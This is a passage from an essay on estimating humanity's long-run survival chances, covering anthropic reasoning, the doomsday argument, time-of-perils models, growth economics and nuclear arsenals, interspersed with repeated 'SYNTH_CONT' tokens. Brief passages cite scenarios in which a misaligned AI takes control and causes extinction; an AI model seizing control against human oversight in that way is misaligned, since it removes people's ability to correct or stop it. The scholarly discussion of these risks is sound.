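Few people would find that estimate comforting, and it is also imprecise. Another common starting assumption, which puts more weight on very high and very low chances, roughly halves it to 0.6% a year. Like eighty years of progress, 81 quiet years are weak evidence against a moderate danger. Even if the true chance were 3.6% a year, a quiet run that long would happen about one time in twenty. Laplace's rule also treats 1962 as a quiet year like any other, so the calculation ignores the evidence from the missile crisis.

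The chance of extinction from nuclear war depends on the share of nuclear wars that would kill everyone. If that share is one in a thousand, as assumed above, a 1.2% annual chance of nuclear war means an annual chance of extinction of about 1 in 83,000, close to the ceiling for all natural risks combined. If the share is one in twenty, the annual chance of extinction is about 1 in 1,700. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war give us no direct evidence of which share is right.

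The rule is even less useful for transition risks. Nobody has yet created a superintelligence, so n is zero and the estimate for the first attempt is one half, which is just the rule's starting assumption. Predicting how such a transition would go requires evidence about the transition itself.

### Nobody is left to record a failure

So far we have treated survival as ordinary evidence, but an extinct species leaves nobody to study its past. Any species that can study its own past will find that it has survived, however dangerous that past was. Researchers call this an observation selection effect, because the conditions needed to make an observation limit what the observer can find.

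Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this effect makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have destroyed them. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe. In their main example, each period of history has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. A period then has a 50% chance of being quiet and a 5% chance of containing an eruption that people survive. Survivors would therefore find eruptions in only 5 of every 55 periods, or about 9%, and would underestimate the true chance by a factor of 5.5. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from history.

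That would undermine the bound on natural risk, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far it could be wrong by adding a second random event to their model, the point at which a species becomes able to study its own past. In their simplest version, this event has the same chance of happening every year. Even if it would normally take far longer than 200,000 years, the bound only loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, because in a very dangerous world the few species that reach that point do so unusually fast. If extinction typically comes within a thousand years, a species that does reach it typically finds only about a thousand years of history behind it, so a long record is still a sign of a safer world.

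The bound fails if a species always takes almost exactly 200,000 years to develop science, because then every species that can ask about its extinction risk has a long record of survival, however high the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed timetable is implausible. Some African communities were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This gap of more than 100,000 years between human groups suggests that the timetable was not fixed.

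The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that no correction is needed. Humanity's survival so far is itself evidence, because it is much more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one. He uses an analogy that at first makes the shadow seem convincing. A woman fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns nothing about small fish, because the net could not have caught any. But if she knew that someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes would themselves be evidence that the pond had no small fish. She should consider all her evidence, including the fact that makes other observations impossible, which in our case is that humanity has lasted this long.

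Suppose that people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, which humanity survived. They know that humanity survives only 10% of eruptions, and they are deciding whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% or 1 in 11.

- Given that humanity survived all eleven periods, finding an eruption in one of them and none in the other ten is about 3.9 times likelier if the chance is 50%. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed.
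- Surviving all eleven periods in the first place is about 281 times likelier if the chance is 1 in 11.
- Taken together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1, and 1 in 11 is the frequency that people actually observe.

Thomas thinks that defenders of the anthropic shadow have used only the part of the evidence that raises the estimated risk. He objects to the correction by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues for the same reason. They take it as given that humans became observers, and so ignore what that fact implies about the risk. When he includes that implication, he gets their original bound.

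A natural objection is that humans can't use their own survival as evidence, because they were bound to observe it. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian called Jill, who watches Earth from a planet with no eruptions. Jill could have seen humanity die out, so nobody doubts that she can learn from its survival. Her human counterpart, Jack, knows the same history and the same odds. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, which seems to have no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. If Jill should conclude that eruptions are rare, so should Jack.

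Thomas assumes, and admits it is controversial, that in ordinary situations people should match their beliefs to the known chances, even when an event also affects how many people exist. Philosophers who reject this assumption can resist his conclusion, but they then have trouble with ordinary coin tosses whenever the result affects population size. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, also defends the simple estimate, although its writer thought there was a high chance of having missed something.

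The same reasoning applies to more recent dangers. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, another forum post, gives an example in which the Cold War carried either a 10% chance of extinction or a higher one. If the higher chance was 90%, survival was nine times as likely in the safer case. If both cases seemed equally likely beforehand, people living afterwards should lower the probability of the dangerous one from 50% to 10%. So on Thomas's account, survival in the nuclear age still counts fully as evidence, though it is only weak evidence against moderate risks.

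### Turning our place in history into a forecast

Another group of arguments concerns where in human history we probably are, rather than which dangers humanity has survived.

In *A grim reckoning*, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1997) describes how he had the idea on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He knew little about the politics and had no reason to think his visit came at a special moment, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the wall in the middle half of its life. At the start of that middle half, its future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He told a friend that the wall had an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

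For a 95% forecast, the same argument puts the observer in the middle 95% of the lifetime. At the early edge, 2.5% of the time has passed and 97.5% remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the late edge, it is 1/39 as long. If our species is 200,000 years old, the forecast is that it will last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott published that interval in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993). The Copernican principle is that we shouldn't assume our position is special, as people did when they put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

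Gott presents this as a warning, but it is less alarming about the near future than it may sound. Under his rule, the chance that something lasts at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). For our species, that gives a 99.95% chance of surviving another century and about a 17% chance of surviving another million years. The rule uses only the age of the species, so it would have given almost the same answers in 1944, before nuclear weapons existed, as in 1946. If we apply it instead to the 81-year-old nuclear age, the 95% interval for the time remaining runs from about two years to about 3,200. The rule provides no way to choose between these two starting points.

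In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) argues that Gott's reasoning goes wrong once people know how old the thing is. Half of the dogs in a large random group will be in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a particular dog, known to be twelve, an even chance of reaching twenty-four. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott replied that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

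Caves considers the rule reasonable only when nobody can identify any time scale on which the thing tends to begin and end. Gott agrees that people should use better data when they have some, but defends applying his formula to humanity on the grounds that we know of only one human race. But we do know some relevant time scales. Fossils show how long other hominins and mammals lasted, and we can date several dangers. Gott points out that his rule gives our species a total lifespan of between 205,000 and 8 million years, which agrees with the figures for other hominins and mammals. But the upper end of that range is about 39 times the lower end, so many different lifespans would fit within it.

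### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a related argument based on counting people instead of years. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) estimates that roughly 50 billion people were born before someone alive today, depending on who in prehistory counts as human. Suppose there are two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live: 100 billion, because humanity ends fairly soon, or 100 trillion, because it spreads to other planets. Suppose also that ordinary evidence, such as what we know about wars and asteroids, makes us 90% confident in the larger total.

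If you treat yourself as a random pick from all the humans who will ever live, you are certain to be among the first 100 billion if the total is 100 billion, but the chance is only 1 in 1,000 if the total is 100 trillion. You know that you are among the first 100 billion, so the weight of the large future is divided by 1,000. It falls from 0.9 to 0.0009, while the weight of the small future stays at 0.1. The probability of the large future is now 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.1), or about 0.9%, down from 90%, even though you have learned nothing new about any danger.

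The argument bears mainly on the indefinite claim. At around 130 million births a year, another 50 billion births would take almost four centuries, so even the "small" future in this example would extend well past 2126.

An essay on the website Edge defends this kind of reasoning as a bet. If everyone who ever lives bets that they are not among the first 0.1% of humans, 99.9% of them will win, although our ancestors ten thousand years ago would have lost. Caves's objection in the dog example applies here too. A bet that most members of a group would win can be a bad one for somebody who knows more about their own case, and people who study particular dangers do know more.

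The argument also has no rule for choosing who belongs in the group, known as the reference class, and different choices lead to different forecasts. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* notes that the same person can run one version for *Homo sapiens* and an overlapping one for the whole genus. The choice matters even more for the future than for the past. If the group includes uploads and other successors, the argument counts against a large posthuman civilisation as well as a large human one. If it includes only *Homo sapiens*, the small total could come about because people changed into something else, without anyone being killed.

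A more direct reply is the self-indication assumption, which holds that your existence is evidence that many people exist, in proportion to their number. In the example, your existence would make the 100-trillion future 1,000 times more likely relative to the small one, and learning that you were born early would make it 1,000 times less likely. The two effects cancel exactly, so you are back at 90%.

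Many philosophers think the assumption behind this result has consequences too implausible to accept. If one theory of the universe contained a trillion times as many people as another, the assumption would give the first odds a trillion times better before anyone had gathered astronomical evidence. Bostrom's *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle* lists a reply he wrote with Ćirković against the assumption. Yet he also calls the doomsday argument inconclusive, though "not for any trivial reason". Thomas answers the doomsday argument without relying on the assumption. He thinks someone who knows that the chance of ruin is 10% should simply believe 10%, regardless of what they would have believed if they had no idea who or when they were.

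A newer argument may escape these replies. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, considers the belief that we live in a critical period on which a vast future depends. If that is right, people alive now are among the most important who will ever exist, which seems very unlikely in advance. That might be a reason to doubt that the future will be vast. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the original's crucial flaw, but he doesn't think we have to accept its conclusion. It causes the most trouble for anyone whose case for an indefinite future depends on our living at a turning point.

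### Many civilisations and many threats

In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) ask what happens to the doomsday argument if the universe contains many civilisations. Some die out early, and others spread across their galaxies and have perhaps a million or a billion times as many members. A random observer is then much more likely to belong to a large civilisation than to a small one. The original argument fails because this cancels the low chance of being born early in a large civilisation.

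A milder form of the doomsday argument remains. If most civilisations became huge, nearly all observers would live in the later stages of huge ones. We live at an early stage, which is evidence that long-lived civilisations are rare. If they are rare, ours will probably not be one of them.

Gerig and colleagues first assume that the share of civilisations that survive could be anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely. Our own chance of survival then starts at 50%. If large civilisations have a million times as many members as small ones, it falls to about 7%. The traditional argument would lower the same 50% to about one in a million.

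The next case has several independent threats, with the same ignorance assumed about each. The chance of surviving N threats is then 1/2^N before considering our place in history. The paper's formula gives these results for the first few values of N, again with large civilisations a million times bigger.

| Independent threats | Chance of surviving all of them beforehand | Chance after allowing for our early position |
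|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |

The final chance of survival depends heavily on what we assume about the number of threats. Gerig and colleagues compare two assumptions that give nearly the same chance of survival beforehand. The final chance is about 2% if very long lists of threats are extremely unlikely, but about four in a million if they are only moderately unlikely. Nobody has evidence good enough to choose between these assumptions. Gerig and colleagues also disagree among themselves about the self-indication assumption, which would remove the effect entirely.

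I would therefore not use any of these arguments to set a probability for humanity's future. But anyone who predicts trillions of descendants should be able to say which of the replies they accept. The middle column of the table, by contrast, requires no view about observers. It comes from multiplying the chances of surviving each threat, and its worst feature is the assumption that each threat is a coin toss. Better evidence about each danger can replace that assumption, but the chances must still be multiplied. To be 90% confident of getting through ten independent threats, a person needs to be about 99% confident, on average, of getting through each one.

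## Calculating how far risk must fall

Eighty-one years without nuclear war do not rule out a human-made risk of 10% or 20% a century. Humanity's chance of surviving a risk of that size depends on how many centuries the risk lasts.

### Survival at a constant risk

The chances of surviving each century multiply, so if the per-century risk r never changes, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n. Ord's considered judgement is that the risk this century is one in six. If every later century were just as dangerous, humanity's chance of survival would be 83% over one century, 48% over four and 16% over ten.

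The two nearer claims therefore need no fall in risk. If the risk is the same every year, a one-in-six risk per century leaves about a 94% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe until 2060 and an 83% chance of avoiding it until 2126. The chance that people will be alive then is somewhat higher, because Ord's figure also covers catastrophes that leave survivors. But anyone who expects humanity to last another thousand years has to explain why r will fall, or why it is already far below one in six.

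The formula also works backwards. For a chance p of lasting n centuries, a constant risk can be no higher than 1 − p^(1/n).

| Time to survive | Highest risk per century for an even chance | Highest risk per century for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 50% | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 6.7% | 1% |
| 100,000 years | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 95,000 |

At a risk of 1% a century, humanity would probably survive the next thousand years but almost certainly not the next million. To get from one in six a century to an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to fall about 2,400-fold. Ending human-made risk might not be enough, because Ord puts natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 a century, which alone would leave only a 37% chance of lasting that long.

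If the risk this century is one in six, the chance of an indefinite future cannot exceed 83%, however far the risk falls in later centuries.

### Existential security

Any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the end. Ord's existential security therefore requires limiting total risk over the whole future. He compares this total to a budget that humanity has to spread over all future generations.

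In Ord's example, the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. Humanity's chance of surviving every century is 0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 and so on, which comes to a little over 90%, even over infinitely many centuries. The chance stays this high because the risks add up to only 10%. If the risk stayed at 1%, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, which Ord points out is only 5% of the time it has already survived.

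If risk starts higher, the same rate of decline leaves a much lower chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. Ord puts the risk this century at one in six. If it shrinks from there by a tenth each century, that chance is only about 17%. If it halves each century, the chance is about 70%. So if Ord's estimate is right, a decline of a tenth per century would probably be too slow to prevent a catastrophe.

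Risk can also fall too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe. Suppose it is 1% in the first century, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain, but humanity would still have about a 91% chance of lasting a million years. Someone who defines "indefinitely" as a million years can accept this pattern if the risk starts low. If it starts at one in six, the chance of lasting that long is about 19%.

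Ord gives two reasons why risk could keep falling without people having to work harder each century. Some work, such as building institutions to manage existential risk, protects many later centuries at once. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, so new ones would eventually stop arriving. Both are possible, but we can't work out from either how fast the risk would fall.

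### How short the time of perils must be

The time of perils hypothesis is the view that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. Writers often credit it to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined planetary civilisations gaining the power to destroy themselves and then either setting limits soon enough to survive or perishing.

Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) starts from a simpler case, using a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. This Simple Model gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of existential catastrophe, r, and treats every such catastrophe as extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it, so the future is worth v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 and so on, which adds up to v(1 − r)/r.

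If we set v to 1, this is the average number of centuries humanity has left. At a risk of 20% a century the average is four, and at 0.1% it is 999.

His time-of-perils model has a high risk r for N centuries and a lower risk, s, in every century after that. The chance of reaching the safer period is (1 − r)^N. The value of the future is then an average of two Simple Models, weighted by that chance:

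[1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × v(1 − s)/s

If extinction risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, humanity has about 641 centuries left on average. If the 20% risk lasts twenty centuries instead, the average drops to about 15 centuries, because the chance of surviving that period is only 1.2%. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% per century, the average is about 65 centuries.

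An average can hide a large chance of early failure, so the table gives the chance of surviving for 100,000 years, the horizon Bostrom uses. The risk during the perilous period is again 20% a century.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | Below 0.01% | 29% | 72% |
| 2 centuries | Below 0.01% | 24% | 58% |
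| 5 centuries | Below 0.01% | 12% | 30% |
| 10 centuries | Below 0.01% | 4% | 10% |
| 20 centuries | Below 0.01% | 0.4% | 1% |

Only two of these fifteen combinations make survival more likely than not, and both require the risk to fall 2,000-fold within two centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with a person who has the same daily chance for a year. The first might well live a long life, but the second will almost certainly die before the danger ends, however safe life would have been afterwards.

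### The value of reducing risk is a separate matter

Thorstad uses these models to estimate the value of reducing existential risk. In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f while leaving later risks unchanged gains f × v, whatever the initial risk r. When r is higher, the same fraction removes more percentage points of risk, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%.

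Humanity's chance of lasting ten centuries is about 11% in the first of those cases and 99% in the second. The value of reducing the risk is the same in both, so we can't use it to judge whether survival is likely.

Reducing risk is much more valuable if the time of perils is short. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during that period and 0.1% per century afterward. If the period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds 16 centuries to humanity's expected future. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same cut adds only 0.4 centuries. If it lasts just one century, a higher risk makes survival less likely but makes a one-tenth cut more valuable.

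Thorstad takes other people's high estimates of present risk and works out what follows from them; he doesn't himself claim that humanity will probably die out soon. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% a century could accept all his mathematics and expect a future of about a thousand centuries. His result is a problem for people who think that the risk is about 20% and that humanity probably has a very long future, because they need the time of perils hypothesis to hold both beliefs.

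In 2022 he called that hypothesis probably false. *High risk, low reward* examines three reasons for believing it (growing wisdom, space settlement and economic growth) and makes the weaker claim that it lacks good support.

Thorstad mainly objects that Sagan and Ord don't say how wisdom would grow or how much it would reduce the risk. He tries to fill in the details for one virtue, unity. A united world would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and fewer than seven times as many as India or China, which each have more than 15%. Thorstad takes twenty as the limit, so unity might make governments care up to twenty times as much about existential risk. Even if this made the risk twenty times smaller, a 20% risk would fall only to 1%, which is still far too high for the 100,000-year horizon. The calculation shows how large an effect someone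 who relies on wisdom has to explain, but it doesn't show that wisdom can't be enough, because it leaves out other ways unity could help, such as preventing war between the countries that unite.

Settling other planets would mostly help with natural risk, which is already a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk. A settlement on Mars might survive an asteroid that hit the Earth, but Thorstad doubts that it would protect people from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease that travellers could carry there.

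He leaves out the argument that superintelligence might end the time of perils by managing the remaining risks. For many people who believe in a time of perils, this is the main reason to expect it to end.

### Dangers that humanity faces only once

The Simple Model fits state risks well but transition risks badly. If people survive the first creation of superintelligence, they don't face that risk again in the next century.

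Suppose the only risk humanity faces is a single dangerous transition with a 20% chance of ruin. In each century, there is an even chance that the transition happens, if it hasn't already. The risk of ruin this century is then 10%. Someone who assumed the risk would stay at 10% would expect only a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries, and almost no chance of surviving a hundred. The true chance of surviving forever is 80%.

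In this example, the per-century risk among worlds that are still intact falls quickly, from 10% to 5.6% and then to 2.9%. It falls even if nobody becomes wiser, because as time passes, it becomes more likely that the transition is already over.

The weak point of this reply is its assumption that there is only one transition and that it leaves no danger behind. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, and the weapons are still dangerous. If each century brought a new technology with a 20% chance of causing ruin, the result would be the same as a constant risk of 20% per century. Anyone who relies on this reply has to give reasons to think that few such transitions remain and that the world will be stable after the last one.

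### Being unsure what the risk is

Nobody knows whether r will stay high, so we should calculate the chance of survival under each possibility and then average the results. Averaging the risks first underestimates the chance of survival.

Suppose we give equal credence to two hypotheses. On one, the risk is 20% in every century. On the other, it is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that.

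- If the risk stays at 20%, the chance of lasting ten centuries is 0.8^10, or about 11%.
- If it falls, the chance is 0.8 × 0.999^9, or about 79%.
- The average is about 45%.

If we had averaged the risks instead, we would have used about 10% for each century after the first and reached 31%. The gap widens over longer periods, and for a hundred centuries the correct method gives 36% while averaging gives about 0.002%. This happens because the dangerous worlds end early, so nearly all the long futures come from the safe ones, and averaging treats those safe worlds as if they had half the risk of the dangerous ones.

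Uncertainty therefore makes a long future more likely than the average risk suggests, but it can't make one likely by itself. If we gave the second hypothesis only 10% credence, the chance of lasting ten centuries would drop to 18%. To raise it to 50%, we would need about 57% credence that the risk falls. Even if the risk were certain to fall to 0.1%, humanity would have almost no chance of lasting a million years.

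Surviving this century would not show which hypothesis was right, because the risk this century is 20% under both. After a second century without catastrophe, credence that risk had fallen should rise only from 50% to about 56%, so people living in 2226 would still have to judge whether it had fallen mostly from the causes of risk.

It is hard to say how likely the fall is before we look at those causes. The record of past survival shows that the risk was low for about 2,000 centuries, so if it is 20% now, it must have risen sharply. One can argue that anyone who accepts such a strange rise should not find a later fall much stranger. A patient's risk of dying, for instance, often rises sharply during an illness and then comes back down. But if large changes in risk are rare, we should expect the present level to last for some time. The fall would also have to be quick and enormous, which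 is a much narrower prediction than a fall of some kind. These considerations make it unreasonable to dismiss the time of perils outright, but I don't think they justify any particular probability.

### Economic growth as a cause of falling risk

The most detailed account of why risk might fall comes from economics. Some economists think pollution follows a Kuznets curve, rising as a country gets richer and falling once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply this idea to existential risk in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

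In one model, the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the total hazard over all future time. If advanced technology never brings the hazard close to zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed of growth. If technology does bring the hazard low enough for X to be finite, faster growth makes survival more likely, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. Stopping growth would eventually be fatal, because the hazard would stay above zero forever. For example, the world may have been safer in 1924 than it is now, but if it were repeatedly returned to that year, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs each time, and one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

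This model gives no reason to think that later technology will be safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say so. Their second model adds a planner who can pay for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = δ₀ × A^α × x^β

Here δ₀ is a constant and A is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum people could consume. The planner chooses x, the share of that maximum people actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky way of producing goods. More technology raises the hazard and less consumption lowers it, and α and β determine how strongly. The planner maximizes total welfare over time but gives less weight to later years, and possibly very little to the distant future.

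Survival forever is possible in this model on two main conditions.

1. β must be greater than α. This means that if technology advances while consumption stays the same, spending all the extra output on safety makes the world safer than before. If β is not greater than α, the hazard can't fall unless people keep cutting their consumption towards zero.

2. γ must be greater than 1. This number describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make a year of life, so a rich society gains little from more consumption and has a great deal to lose by dying. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard does fall, but only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and catastrophe is still certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero.

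When both conditions hold, the hazard first rises with technology, because poorer people would rather consume than pay for safety. Later it falls, eventually at a rate of (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) times the growth rate of technology. In their illustration, α is 1, β is 2, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, or about a third each century, compared with a tenth in Ord's example.

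The simulation starts in about 1949 and has a hazard of 0.1% a year today. The hazard rises for roughly another 25 years, then starts to fall. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe from today on is about 65%. If the hazard instead stayed at today's level, the chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be about 37%.

This 65% illustrates the mechanism and shouldn't be used in a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take γ and the growth rate from mainstream economics, but they choose the remaining values partly so that today's hazard matches a well-known figure and the turning point comes at about year 100. Nobody has measured α or β for existential risk. If α were larger than β, catastrophe would be unavoidable in the same model.

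We also can't infer from present spending whether society will act to reduce the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think the true figure, including the cost of regulation, is much higher. In their basic model, a society spends nothing on safety until the turning point. Low spending today is therefore consistent both with a rational society that has yet to change course and with a society that never will.

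### Who does the planning

Thorstad calls the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he raises several objections to Aschenbrenner's earlier draft, in which risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a separate safety industry. He argues that the largest dangers, such as engineered diseases and hostile AI, come more from technology than from consumption. He adds that safety research can also create risks, since a technology that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it.

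Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model withstands his criticism. It answers the first objection, because technology now raises the hazard directly. The second objection still partly applies, because the model assumes that giving up consumption always reduces risk somewhat, which might not be true in the asteroid case. Aschenbrenner himself acknowledged in the early draft that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly.

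I think Thorstad's third objection is the most serious. The model describes what a planner would choose for the whole world, but no such planner exists. Safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. Elections also come every few years, while much of the harm from extinction would fall on people who cannot vote yet. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the early draft, points out that countries, however rich, may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest. Growth would then make people more willing to pay for safety but no less afraid of each other. The 2024 paper partly allows for this, since its conclusion that faster growth is safer has an exception for sufficiently extreme policy failures.

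It also contains an example in which faster growth makes extinction certain. Suppose safety measures improve on a timetable that growth can't speed up, dividing the hazard by (1 + t)^2, while technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, the total hazard over all time is finite and humanity may survive forever. If faster growth raises k to 1.5, the total becomes infinite and humanity can't survive forever. Treaties and habits of trust between rivals may well develop on such a timetable, because money can't always speed them up.

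Transition risk, the danger that comes from developing new technologies, complicates the matter further. If each technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, developing it sooner only brings the danger forward. If developing many technologies at once makes each of them more dangerous, faster growth raises the total risk. The newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. *Strategy* (2026), an article in the business newsletter 2PM, takes this to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. That overstates the finding, because the passage the article quotes allows for a limit on the safest growth rate, and the world could already be above it.

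AI could break the link between wealth and safety in another way. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. They think it could raise economic growth towards 20% or 30% a year. In some of their scenarios, an AI whose goals conflict with ours takes control and humanity dies out at once. In others, extinction comes later, after the risk has built up in the background. Growth can help bring on the takeover, because companies that keep slow human decision-makers lose business to those that hand decisions to machines.

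Growiec and Prettner agree with Trammell and Aschenbrenner about what a careful planner would want. If there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, enormous wealth is not worth much risk of extinction. Their planner would spend heavily on making AI safer, and might not build transformative AI at all unless the risk could fall to zero. They also conclude that the world now invests far too little in AI safety, which suggests that nobody is acting as this planner would. The Kuznets curve depends on people being able to choose safety once they are rich enough to want it. Growiec and Prettner expect the kind of takeover they describe to be irreversible, so people could no longer make that choice afterward.

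## Checking the accounts of safety from nuclear war, pandemics and planetary disaster

Models of economic growth can show that a rich society would want to pay for safety, but not what it would buy. The researcher Carl Shulman listed seven developments in a September 2022 comment on the EA Forum post *The discount rate is not zero*. He thought they would quite likely bring the risk of existential catastrophe close to zero within a few centuries, if civilisation survives that long. The EA Forum's reference entry *Time of perils* quotes his list as the argument that the dangerous period will be fairly short.

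### Seven developments that could end the danger

A full account of safety needs a safe end state, a mechanism for reaching it, somebody to pay for it, and a reason why the result would last. Shulman's comment is only a few lines long and mostly gives end states and mechanisms, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from what each development would require.

| End state | Mechanism | Who would have to pay | What would have to last |
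|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters cannot destroy civilisation | Wealth and better technology | Governments | The wealth and the technology |
| Diseases cannot spread far | Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation everywhere | Governments, employers and building owners | Upkeep between outbreaks |
| Neutral countries survive a nuclear winter | Advanced technology, presumably for producing food | Countries that expect to stay neutral | Readiness for a war that may never come |
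| Economies regrow after a disruption | Cheap local production | Ordinary buyers, if it is cheap enough | Local skills and materials |
| A disaster in one place leaves people elsewhere | Space settlement | Governments or rich founders, for a long time | Settlements that need nothing from Earth |
| Hostile AI cannot take over | Aligned AI blocks it | AI companies and governments | The alignment, and the lead over rivals |
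| No state starts a war with weapons of mass destruction | AI systems enforce treaties | The states that sign | The enforcement, for billions of years |

If the world reached these end states, it would be safe enough even for the indefinite claim. A critic suggested that hostile AI alone might still pose a risk of 1% to 5% a century. Shulman answered that he would put it at about one in a million, leaving aside exotic possibilities such as someone switching off a computer simulation we live in. At that rate, humanity would have a 99% chance of lasting another million years. He thinks we are more than 50% likely to get there.

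He expects safety to last because he thinks the world will keep changing until it reaches a stable condition, and then stay there. But extinction is also a stable condition, and a global dictatorship might be another. Suppose each century has a 2% chance of making the world permanently safe and a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. The world then has a two-in-three chance of eventually becoming safe. If we swap the two numbers, the chance is one in three. So the argument needs evidence from the individual dangers that the safe outcome is more likely.

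*The discount rate is not zero* takes the opposite view, arguing that old threats linger, new ones keep arriving and all of them keep getting easier to use. It calculates that humanity can expect to last about another 8,200 years. One commenter adds that the danger grows with the number of people who can cause it. A risk that is acceptable with ten high-security disease laboratories might be too high with a hundred, and a cold war among twenty powers could need much heavier policing than one between two.

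### Nuclear arsenals after New START

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) puts the total at about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83%. Most of the cuts came in the 1990s.

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that about 9,745 warheads are available for armed forces to use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Part of that increase comes from a new assessment of Russia's forces. Still, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the usable number has risen for nine years in a row. Kristensen and Korda think countries may soon add warheads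 faster than they dismantle old ones.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited the world's two largest nuclear arsenals until February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty's expiry left the two countries without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). It also ended the official figures that outsiders had used to track deployed forces. Without those figures, it is harder to detect growth in the arsenals, and so harder to check any case for survival that relies on them shrinking.

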